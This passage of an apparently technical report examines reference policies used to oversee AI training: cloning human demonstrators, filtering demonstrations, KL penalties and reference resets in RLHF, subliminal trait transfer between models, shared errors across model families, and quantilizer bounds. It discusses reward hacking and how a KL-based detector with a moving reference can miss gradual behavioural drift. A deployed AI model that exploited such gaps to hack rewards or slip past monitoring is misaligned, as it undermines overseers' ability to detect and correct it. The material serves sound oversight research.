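The pandemic policy is a clone of several strategies, some written by hand and some that real governments followed during COVID-19. Cloning a mixture of strategies can produce one that nobody ever followed. Locking down early and locking down late may each be part of a coherent plan, but a clone of both chooses each step separately and can switch between the plans unless the record shows which one is under way.

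The fourth policy is a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. This kind of fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with words as the actions. Most of the demonstrators were not people here either, because AlpacaFarm draws on the Alpaca data, and an OpenAI model wrote the answers in that data.

Of the four, only the pandemic policy is based on records of what people in charge actually did. That is fine for experiments that only need a decent reference with room for improvement. In a fifth, toy environment, Laidlaw and colleagues created that room by training a good policy and then making it act at random 10% of the time. But the experiments offer little evidence about references built from the behaviour of people who get tired, distracted or careless.

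Developers who record people have to think about who agrees to take part. Drivers who accept a camera in the car are probably not typical, and may drive better while it is running. Developers can check for this by comparing the drivers' following distances with measurements from roadside sensors on the same roads. If developers choose only the best drivers, the recordings will contain few examples of how to get out of trouble, because these drivers seldom get into it. A model trained to imitate them will need those examples.

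### What the record leaves out

People act on more than the sensors capture. Suppose a driver passing a parked van sometimes sees a child's feet underneath it and brakes, but the camera sits too high to show them. In general, if the demonstrator acts on the recorded situation $o$ and on something unrecorded, $u$, then the best possible imitator learns the average

$$\pi(a\,|\,o)=\sum_u P(u\,|\,o)\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a\,|\,o,u).$$

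If there is a child behind one van in ten, the imitator brakes with probability 0.1 at every van. No driver behaved like that, and more recordings will not correct the error. If a monitored car has a lower camera that detects the child, and it brakes with certainty, its KL divergence from the imitator is $\log 10$, or about 2.3, even though braking is correct.

When the data leave out information that demonstrators act on, the demonstrators usually seem to act differently in identical situations. Sometimes recording more data solves this. A PID controller's dose depends on past readings as well as the current one, and the imitator that Laidlaw and colleagues trained receives the patient's glucose and insulin history. In other cases, the demonstrator has information that the imitator can never get. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,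 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained an imitator to play Super Mario Bros. from features of the screen image. Their demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact consequences of each move.

An imitator can also attach an action to the wrong cue. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. The demonstrations used both methods equally often and contained the information needed to choose between them, but each method appeared more often with a different background colour. When tested in front of the colour associated with horizontal pulls, the imitator often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts.

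### Filtering the demonstrations

The simplest filter keeps the recordings in which the task succeeded. This works well when failures are common and easy to see. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) tested a version for cases where someone has checked only a few recordings. Their method starts with a small set of known successes, ten in the main tests. It scores every other recorded action by whether training on it would push the network in the same direction as training on an action from one of those successes. It then keeps the recordings with the highest average scores.

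In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, 99.4% of the recorded steps the filter kept came from successes, and a policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival filter. When a real robot arm had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%, averaged over three runs. In both tests the researchers set the filter to keep as many recordings as there were true successes, a number that a developer with unchecked data would not know.

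Driving is much less suited to filtering by outcome. Crashes are so rare that a habitual tailgater can easily pass the filter for years. Agia and colleagues had a similar case, in which every demonstration succeeded but some taught a fragile method. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations, and picked it up and moved it first in the rest. When the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, sliding became unreliable, and the clone, which always slid the bin, failed every time.

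Their remedy is to run the clone, note which runs succeed, estimate how strongly each demonstration influenced the actions in those runs, and remove the demonstrations that pushed the clone towards failure. With data filtered or selected this way, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts, with 25 attempts per policy. Another filter, which favours consistent, predictable demonstrations, kept too many slides. On standard benchmarks, too, the demonstrations with the best quality labels did not always produce the best clones, and on one task removing almost any demonstration made the clone worse.

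This remedy keeps whatever behaviour raises measured success, so it moves the reference policy away from what people do and towards what scores well. If the measure is a flawed proxy, it can select the behaviour that the reference should help to detect.

A less drastic option is to keep all the demonstrations and give better demonstrators more weight in training. Where there are no test scores, a developer can estimate skill from the recordings by assuming that everyone is attempting the same good policy and that weaker demonstrators stray from it more. Beliaev and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2022 that estimates the policy and each person's skill together. But demonstrators who differ from the majority may be the more skilled ones. If most drivers tailgate, for example, the method can rate the few who keep their distance as the least skilled.

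### Which faults a filter can find

Other filters check only for signs of poor quality, so they need neither outcomes nor good examples. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven of them on a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller supplied clean demonstrations, and Bedi damaged 40% of them. In one set of tests the damage was mild, such as shaky movements or a recording that stops early. In the other, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object. The table gives each filter's AUROC for distinguishing damaged demonstrations from clean ones, and how often a clone trained on the filtered data succeeded.

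| Filter | Mild damage: AUROC | Mild damage: success | Dropped object: AUROC | Dropped object: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Unusual action statistics (isolation forest) | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Variety of actions (entropy) | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Distance from the most similar demonstrations | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48.0% |
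| Agreement with the whole dataset | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Perfect filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

Bedi attributes this to cloning averaging over demonstrations. Shakiness goes in all directions and mostly cancels out, but opening the gripper too early is the same mistake every time, so averaging preserves it. Only the two filters that used the paths of the arm and object as well as the actions detected the dropped object. Even the better of the two recovered less than half of the lost performance.

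The success rates are rough, since each is an average over three training runs. The smoothness filter's 70.0% success rate on the mildly damaged data is probably luck, because the filter was no better than chance at finding the damage. Bedi also chose the dropped-object fault knowing that it would be hard to detect from action statistics.

Smoothness filters have done better elsewhere. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% higher success rate on a simulated two-armed task after keeping the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations, and a 20% improvement on a real pushing task with half the data. These findings are compatible with Bedi's if the unskilled operators in those datasets were mainly jerky, though a smoothness filter would still keep mistakes that were made smoothly.

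Tailgating is a smooth mistake. It is steady, looks deliberate and is tied to a particular situation, so it resembles the dropped object more than the shaky arm. It may also be harder to filter out. Bedi's clean demonstrations were a 60% majority, and filters that look for outliers depend on something like that majority. If most drivers tailgate, these filters would discard the careful ones.

### Why small copying errors grow

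Even with perfect demonstrations, an imitator makes some mistakes of its own, and they can lead to others. If a car trained on recordings of human driving drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane, it encounters a view that is rare in those recordings. It has had less training on such views, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that the imitator chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in situations that the demonstrator encounters, and that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps the expected number of such mistakes is $\epsilon T$, and each can spoil at most $T$ steps. If $C$ is total cost, then

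$$C(\pi_{\text{imitator}}) \le C(\pi_{\text{demo}}) + \epsilon T^2.$$

An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps can therefore lead to a total loss of up to 10. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the maximum would be 0.1.

That is a worst case, but simple tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. A model that only has to repeat a symbol might switch to the wrong one with probability 0.001 at each step. After a switch, it repeats the wrong symbol until it happens to switch back. By their formula, it would get 4.7 of 100 symbols wrong on average.

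More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a track floating in space, and trained an imitator on the laps. The imitator kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover. The Mario imitator also often got stuck against obstacles, because its demonstrator always jumped well before reaching them and never showed what to do when standing right against one.

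Their solution, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections in the situations that the imitator itself gets into:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

After 15 rounds, with about one lap of new data in each, the kart no longer fell off. The theory behind the method replaces one factor of $T$ with $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$, the example above gives 0.3 instead of 10. Where one mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large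 as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

Corrections have practical limits too. A driver looking at a picture of a skid at a desk may answer differently than they would at the wheel. The demonstrator's own cost also appears on the right-hand side of both bounds, so corrections bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's faults. For a detector like Polynomaly's, which consults the trusted policy in situations that the monitored system reaches, it would make sense to also collect corrections in those situations.

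Later theory has changed the picture in both directions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no method can avoid the quadratic cost, even one that can question the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, then found assumptions under which plain cloning avoids it. The demonstrator must be deterministic, the same network must make the decisions at every step, and training must use the logarithmic loss given at the start of this section. With $n$ recordings, a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward of at most $R$, the shortfall is then at most proportional to

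$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

whereas the older analysis had an extra factor of $T$. If the total reward grows in proportion to $T$, the shortfall grows linearly instead of quadratically.

People rarely meet these conditions. The proof assumes that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, but it doesn't if the demonstrator acted on information missing from the record. People are also not deterministic, and Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic scaling can return for random demonstrators unless mistakes are fairly easy to recover from.

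Steering and braking raise a further difficulty because they are continuous quantities, not choices from a list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable by itself. This is again a worst case. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions did not get worse on longer tasks. The *Pitfalls* analysis also suggests that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends exploring deliberately while recording demonstrations and having the imitator commit to several actions at a time. For example, a driver on a test track could let the car drift on purpose and then record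 the recovery.

### Comparing the copy with the people

A developer can first test how well the imitator predicts recordings it did not see in training. This measures $\epsilon$ only in situations the demonstrators reached, so an imitator with a low $\epsilon$ can still drive a kart off the track. The developer therefore also has to let the imitator act by itself and compare its results, and the situations it reaches, with the demonstrators'. In Bedi's tests, the scripted controller succeeded essentially every time, but clones trained on its clean demonstrations succeeded only 62.7% of the time in one set of tests and 72.0% in the other. The copying introduced all of those failures, partly because the clones had only a noisy estimate of the object's position, which the controller knew exactly.

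People also differ from one another, and the size of those differences helps us judge how accurate the imitator needs to be. If the imitator differs from a driver no more than other drivers do, it is probably good enough for an overseer's purposes, although small gaps matter more once a system trains against the imitator and can exploit them.

An imitator can be better than its demonstrators. Suppose every driver brakes late on a random 5% of approaches. Braking on time is then always the most probable action, so an imitator that always takes the most probable action never brakes late. An imitator that samples from the learned probabilities brakes late as often as the drivers do, so a developer should decide which of the two is the reference. Both imitators still make a mistake that most of the drivers make most of the time.

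### Doing better than the best demonstrator

To get past a common mistake, a developer needs some information about which behaviour is better. Rankings are a cheap form of it. T-REX, a method that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, starts from demonstrations that someone has put in order from worst to best. It learns a reward function $\hat r$ by assuming that demonstration $j$ beats demonstration $i$ with probability

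$$\frac{\exp \hat R(j)}{\exp \hat R(i)+\exp \hat R(j)},$$

where $\hat R$ is the sum of $\hat r$ over a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises $\hat r$. On Atari games and simulated robots, the result often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

The method works by extrapolation. Given three drivers who keep gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, ranked from worst to best, it can infer that longer gaps are better and learn to keep two seconds. But the rankings don't rule out a gap of ten seconds, which would bring traffic close to a standstill. The learned reward is a proxy, so the policy that maximises it can hack it. An overseer who uses this policy as a reference replaces the demonstrators' faults with those of the learned reward.

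A more recent method keeps the flawed reference and compares a trained policy with it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written proxy reward and a reference policy that may be far from optimal, such as a rule of thumb or a policy already in use. They train a policy on the proxy, show a judge pairs of runs, one from each policy, and ask which is better. They use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, then repeat the process. The correction mainly lowers rewards that the proxy set too high, since these are the usual cause of reward hacking.

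On Pan and colleagues' benchmark environments, this matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. However, the judge in these experiments was simulated from the true reward, and real people would make systematic mistakes that it did not. The division of labour is still attractive when the baseline is flawed, because the reference only has to provide a run worth comparing, and the judge can prefer the other run.

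## Building a reference from earlier models

Earlier models are easy to use as references. A policy already in use assigns a probability to every action, so it needs no demonstrators, recordings or cloning. An overseer can query it in any situation, as often as necessary, and get exact probabilities, whereas a human driver gives one action at a time and gets tired.

People also know more about an earlier model than about a new one. Pan and colleagues, for example, trusted small networks because those networks had earned acceptable reward without hacking. This knowledge helps an overseer allow for an earlier model's faults, though it doesn't remove them. If last year's model is known to invent legal citations, its agreement with a new model about a citation is weak evidence that the citation is real.

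### The model before reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text; supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers; and reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference for the last stage is often the fine-tuned model, saved just before reinforcement learning begins. Some developers skip fine-tuning and use the pretrained model as the reference instead.

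The model from just before reinforcement learning is a convenient reference because it and the trained model divide text into the same tokens, so their probabilities are comparable. The divergence between them starts at zero, and reinforcement learning causes any later increase. But the two models share every fault from the earlier stages of training, so the divergence doesn't measure those faults.

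Nobody can add up the KL divergence over all possible answers. Training code samples an answer $y$ from the current model $\pi$ and estimates the divergence from that answer's tokens:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}.$$

The effect of this number depends on where the code uses it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting it from the reward gives the intended pull towards the reference, while adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, gives a pull that averages out to zero and leaves only noise, so a training recipe can list a penalty that has no useful effect.

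### How common the penalty still is

Most of the recent recipes that researchers cite no longer penalize distance from a fixed reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on these later stages of training, Lambert adds GLM-5 and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL keep a penalty but move the reference during training.

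Sources disagree about whether Kimi K2 kept the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that did, but Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The disagreement may be about definitions. Huang and colleagues describe Kimi's training method as implicitly tying the model to its own recent version, without a separate penalty term.

Researchers chose these examples to illustrate a trend, and all of them come from developers who publish their methods, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. Developers seem to keep the penalty mainly where a learned reward model supplies the score. Lambert's explanation is that models are much less prone to over-optimise a reward that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. The penalty also reduces performance. In *A Comedy of Estimators*,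 larger penalties lowered scores for both models tested. The TMax developers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but reduced the reward, and they chose not to use one.

Developers training models on long tasks with many tool calls now worry that the copy of the model that generates attempts can fall out of step with the copy that training updates. Newer methods limit that gap instead of the distance from the starting model, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model can still help. When *A Comedy of Estimators* let the two copies drift well apart, training was unstable without this penalty, but a penalty of only 0.005 kept it stable.

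It is less clear how much protection against reward hacking developers give up. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model against a judge model that did not reason before scoring, with penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, and found similar hacking at every strength. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school maths with another model as judge, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, though they ran each setup only once.

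A reference is still useful for monitoring when it has no role in training. Lambert shows a healthy run where the KL penalty is set to zero but the training software still records the KL divergence, and says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. This may be better for an overseer, because the model was not trained to keep the divergence low. But if the training recipe no longer uses a reference, someone has to save one deliberately.

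### Moving the reference

A *reference reset* replaces the reference with the current model partway through training. The penalty then drops to zero, which lets training change the model further.

The long-run effect follows from a standard result. If $\pi_0$ is the original reference, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a single stage is

$$\pi_1(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_0(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

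Now make $\pi_1$ the reference and train again. The exponential factor applies a second time, and after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_0(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right).$$

This is the optimum for a single stage with the penalty divided by $k$, so five stages at 0.05 act like one at 0.01. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. That answer is about 7 times as likely as the other after one stage at 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely after five. If the extra 0.1 comes from a loophole, the final model will choose the hack over the other answer almost every time, even though the penalty looks strict at every stage.

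Contrary to this argument, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than a weaker penalty. Their models summarised Reddit posts, and a large "gold" reward model stood in for true human preferences. A smaller reward model, trained on the gold model's judgements, supplied the proxy reward. The table shows the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a human-written one.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
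|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty they tried matched the resets. They also compared a fixed reference at a penalty of 0.06 with resets at 0.3, settings that should be equivalent after five stages. The proxy rewards were similar, as expected from the formula, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty on the same schedule closed only part of the gap.

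Their explanation is that the reward rises quickly in each stage and levels off, and if training continues, the model settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. A sharp peak in the proxy reward is suspicious, because a tiny change to a summary should seldom make it much better or worse. The reward model should therefore be more accurate in flat regions, and a reset lets the next stage start from one. In their measurements, flatness and the reward model's accuracy improved together late in each stage.

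The explanation is plausible but not yet firmly established. The proof assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a proxy can be both flat and wrong in some regions. The benefit didn't carry over to their second task, general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, where resets slightly beat a fixed reference for the smallest of three models and did worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

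Huang and colleagues have a different argument for resets. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but ordinary training first makes that answer extremely rare. The average reward still rises, because the model moves towards answers that are decent but not the best. Progress then stalls, because the model produces the best answer too rarely to learn much from it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to get near the optimum, and a weak penalty corrects the model only once the damage is severe. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement.

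This is a worst case, and the theory is about maximizing whatever reward the developer supplies. When that reward is a flawed proxy, maximizing it faster is not obviously good.

### What a student takes from its teacher

Resets and fine-tuning both pass behaviour from one model to the next, and some of it passes in ways that are hard to see. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the procedure:

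1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Nief and colleagues tested this with a Qwen model and 10,000 lists of numbers. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and reached 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

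Cloud and colleagues' theory requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. The teacher's weights are then the student's plus a small change, and training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs tends to push its weights in the direction of that change. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary.

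In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small Pythia models that differ in known ways. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% beat every control, but the median gain was only 0.8 points. Chance would rarely put more than about 2% of students above every control. A shared start therefore greatly strengthens the effect but is not strictly necessary.

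The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and freezes the rest. The transfer depended on the number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a much smaller model. These experiments are mostly about favourite animals, so they are weak evidence that a habit like cheating on tests would pass on as easily.

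Another of Tang and colleagues' experiments is more relevant to reference policies. The student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probability for each next token. The loss was the KL divergence from student to teacher, which is the usual RLHF penalty with the teacher in place of the reference. Preferences transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for the preferred animal's name, and removing animal names from the loss cut the transfer sharply. A penalty that pulls a model towards a reference from another family might therefore give it that reference's quirks. Usually the model starts as a copy of its reference, so the penalty would mainly make it harder for the model to lose the quirks it already has.

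More data from a teacher can strengthen the transfer of its traits to a student. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measure of transfer rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Leaving out the first token in each example at which the teacher differed from the untrained student lowered these figures only to 1.1 and 7.1, so removing the most obvious traces is not enough to prevent transfer.

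### Errors that models share

A reference and a monitored system may share faults if both learned from the same teacher. The evidence suggests that taking the reference from a different family of models helps less than one would hope.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. In earlier work on other questions, the correlation between human forecasters' errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

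Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what a change of family is worth. They had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal states as well as from their answers. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

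$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With one method of reading internal states, the correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. Both models in a pair accepted false claims only slightly less often across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, they did so slightly more often across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair matters far more than whether the two models are related.

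Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. Under the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate reference from the same family can therefore be a better check than a less accurate one from another family. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on the questions they both get wrong, so the errors that remain are increasingly shared.

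When a reference and a new model disagree, a third model used as a judge may favour whichever one it is related to, for reasons unrelated to quality. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges prefer their own writing, and that a weaker model supervises a stronger one less well when their outputs are similar. Adjudication is safer with evidence from outside the models, such as whether a program runs.

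### Which model to keep, and when to replace it

For monitoring, the best default is probably the fine-tuned model from just before reinforcement learning, because it is the last version without hacks learned from the reward. The pretrained model is a poor substitute because it hasn't learned to answer questions in the expected form, so much of the monitored model's distance from it would come from format. A later release has a record in real use, but it has also been through reinforcement learning and may have learned to exploit the reward. A developer can keep both, since storing an old model costs very little compared with training a new one.

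The training reference and the monitoring reference don't have to be the same model, and resetting them together is risky. Suppose a driving policy either tailgates or keeps a safe gap. It starts out tailgating with probability 0.05, and each of nine updates adds 0.1 until the probability reaches 0.95. The KL divergence of each version from the previous one is at most about 0.07, but the divergence of the last version from the original is 2.65. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would miss the whole change if its reference moved with every update, but would catch it by the second update if its reference stayed fixed.

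Resetting the training reference makes sense after the reward has levelled off. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, longer stages generally gave better results but took more computing, and they settled on stages of 200 training steps. Before each reset, someone should check the current model against evidence other than the training reward. If the model has already learned a hack and uses it 90% of the time, the reset makes that hack part of the reference behavior. A model that later cut its use to 1% would have a KL divergence of about 2.2 from the new reference, so the penalty would discourage the correction.

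An overseer also needs a record of where each model came from, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The two models have no publicly stated link. Testing a teacher model also doesn't show everything it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the start or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the start passed on much less of the bias.

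A useful record would list the starting weights, the training data, the date of each reset and the reward in use at the time. It should also list every model that wrote or graded training data and the number of examples each one supplied. If someone later finds a fault in one of those models, they can use the record to identify which references may have inherited it.

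## What staying close to the reference does and does not guarantee

A record of where a reference came from helps a developer find the reference's faults, but some will remain. The developer therefore needs to know how much harm a system can do while staying close to a flawed reference. Several theorems give an answer, and almost all of them measure harm or improvement relative to the reference.

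### Quantilizers

One of the earliest guarantees came from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. Taylor's system, a *quantilizer*, chooses an action in four steps:

1. List the actions the reference might take, with their probabilities.
2. Rank them by proxy reward.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the reference's probability.
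4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the reference's probabilities.

With $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the reference. As $q$ approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action the reference would ever take.

Let $D(a)$ be the reference's probability for action $a$ and $Q_q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Step 4 divides the remaining probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

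$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

Suppose a reference driver does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may do it in as many as 1 of every 100. That worst case occurs when the proxy ranks all the dangerous actions in the top 1%. If danger were unrelated to rank, the rate would stay at 1 in 10,000. But a proxy that rewards speed will tend to rank actions like cutting in highly, so the worst case is plausible.

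The bound on the quantilizer's harm is a multiple of the reference's harm. If the driver is dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, the same quantilizer may be dangerous in up to 100 times as many, or 1 of every 10.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected proxy reward. The more common approach, maximising a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the reference, has no such limit in general. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a system using this approach usually settles on one best action. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, the reference gives any exact action a probability of zero, so the system makes its chosen action infinitely more likely than the reference does, and the possible harm has no limit.

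MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends heavily on the choice of reference and does badly in repeated games. Repeated games are a problem partly because the factor of $1/q$ compounds. A system that keeps the better half of the reference's actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the reference.

### When the hidden effects can be good

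Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be harmful. Carey examines what happens without that assumption. Let $U$ be the proxy reward and $I$ the part of the true reward that the designer left out. Suppose that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over the reference's actions and never exceeds $c$ for any action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U+I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

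The last term matters when people do good that nobody recorded. Suppose drivers sometimes cut in and sometimes let others merge, the proxy ignores both, and the two cancel on average, so $k = 0$. If $c = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer can still lose up to 99, because it may keep cutting in but stop letting others merge. A human baseline that looks harmless on average therefore protects less well than one that seldom does harm.

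If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizers lose their guarantee. If hidden losses do have a limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation offers a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers with human demonstrations of three games, altering the rewards so that ordinary reinforcement learning would exploit them. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, and ordinary training taught it to lean and fall over. The quantilizers cloned only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards, and they did better than ordinary training in all three games. Compared with cloning every demonstration, keeping the top 1% helped a lot in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

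One of those two was a pinball game, the only task of the three where the guarantee applied. The theory describes a quantilizer that knows the reference's exact probabilities, but Carey's had to learn from samples. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four games, which is very little data to learn from.

### A guarantee of improvement

A quantilizer's bound limits harm without promising that the system will be any better than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound that can promise an improvement. It uses these quantities:

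- $r$, the correlation between the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ over the situations and actions that the reference runs into;
- $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$, the standard deviations of the two rewards over those same situations and actions;
- the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy $\pi$ and the reference,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

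Write $G$ for the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference, in units of $\sigma_R$, and $\tilde G$ for its gain in proxy reward, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. If $r$ is positive and the new policy never does anything in any situation that the reference would never do there, then

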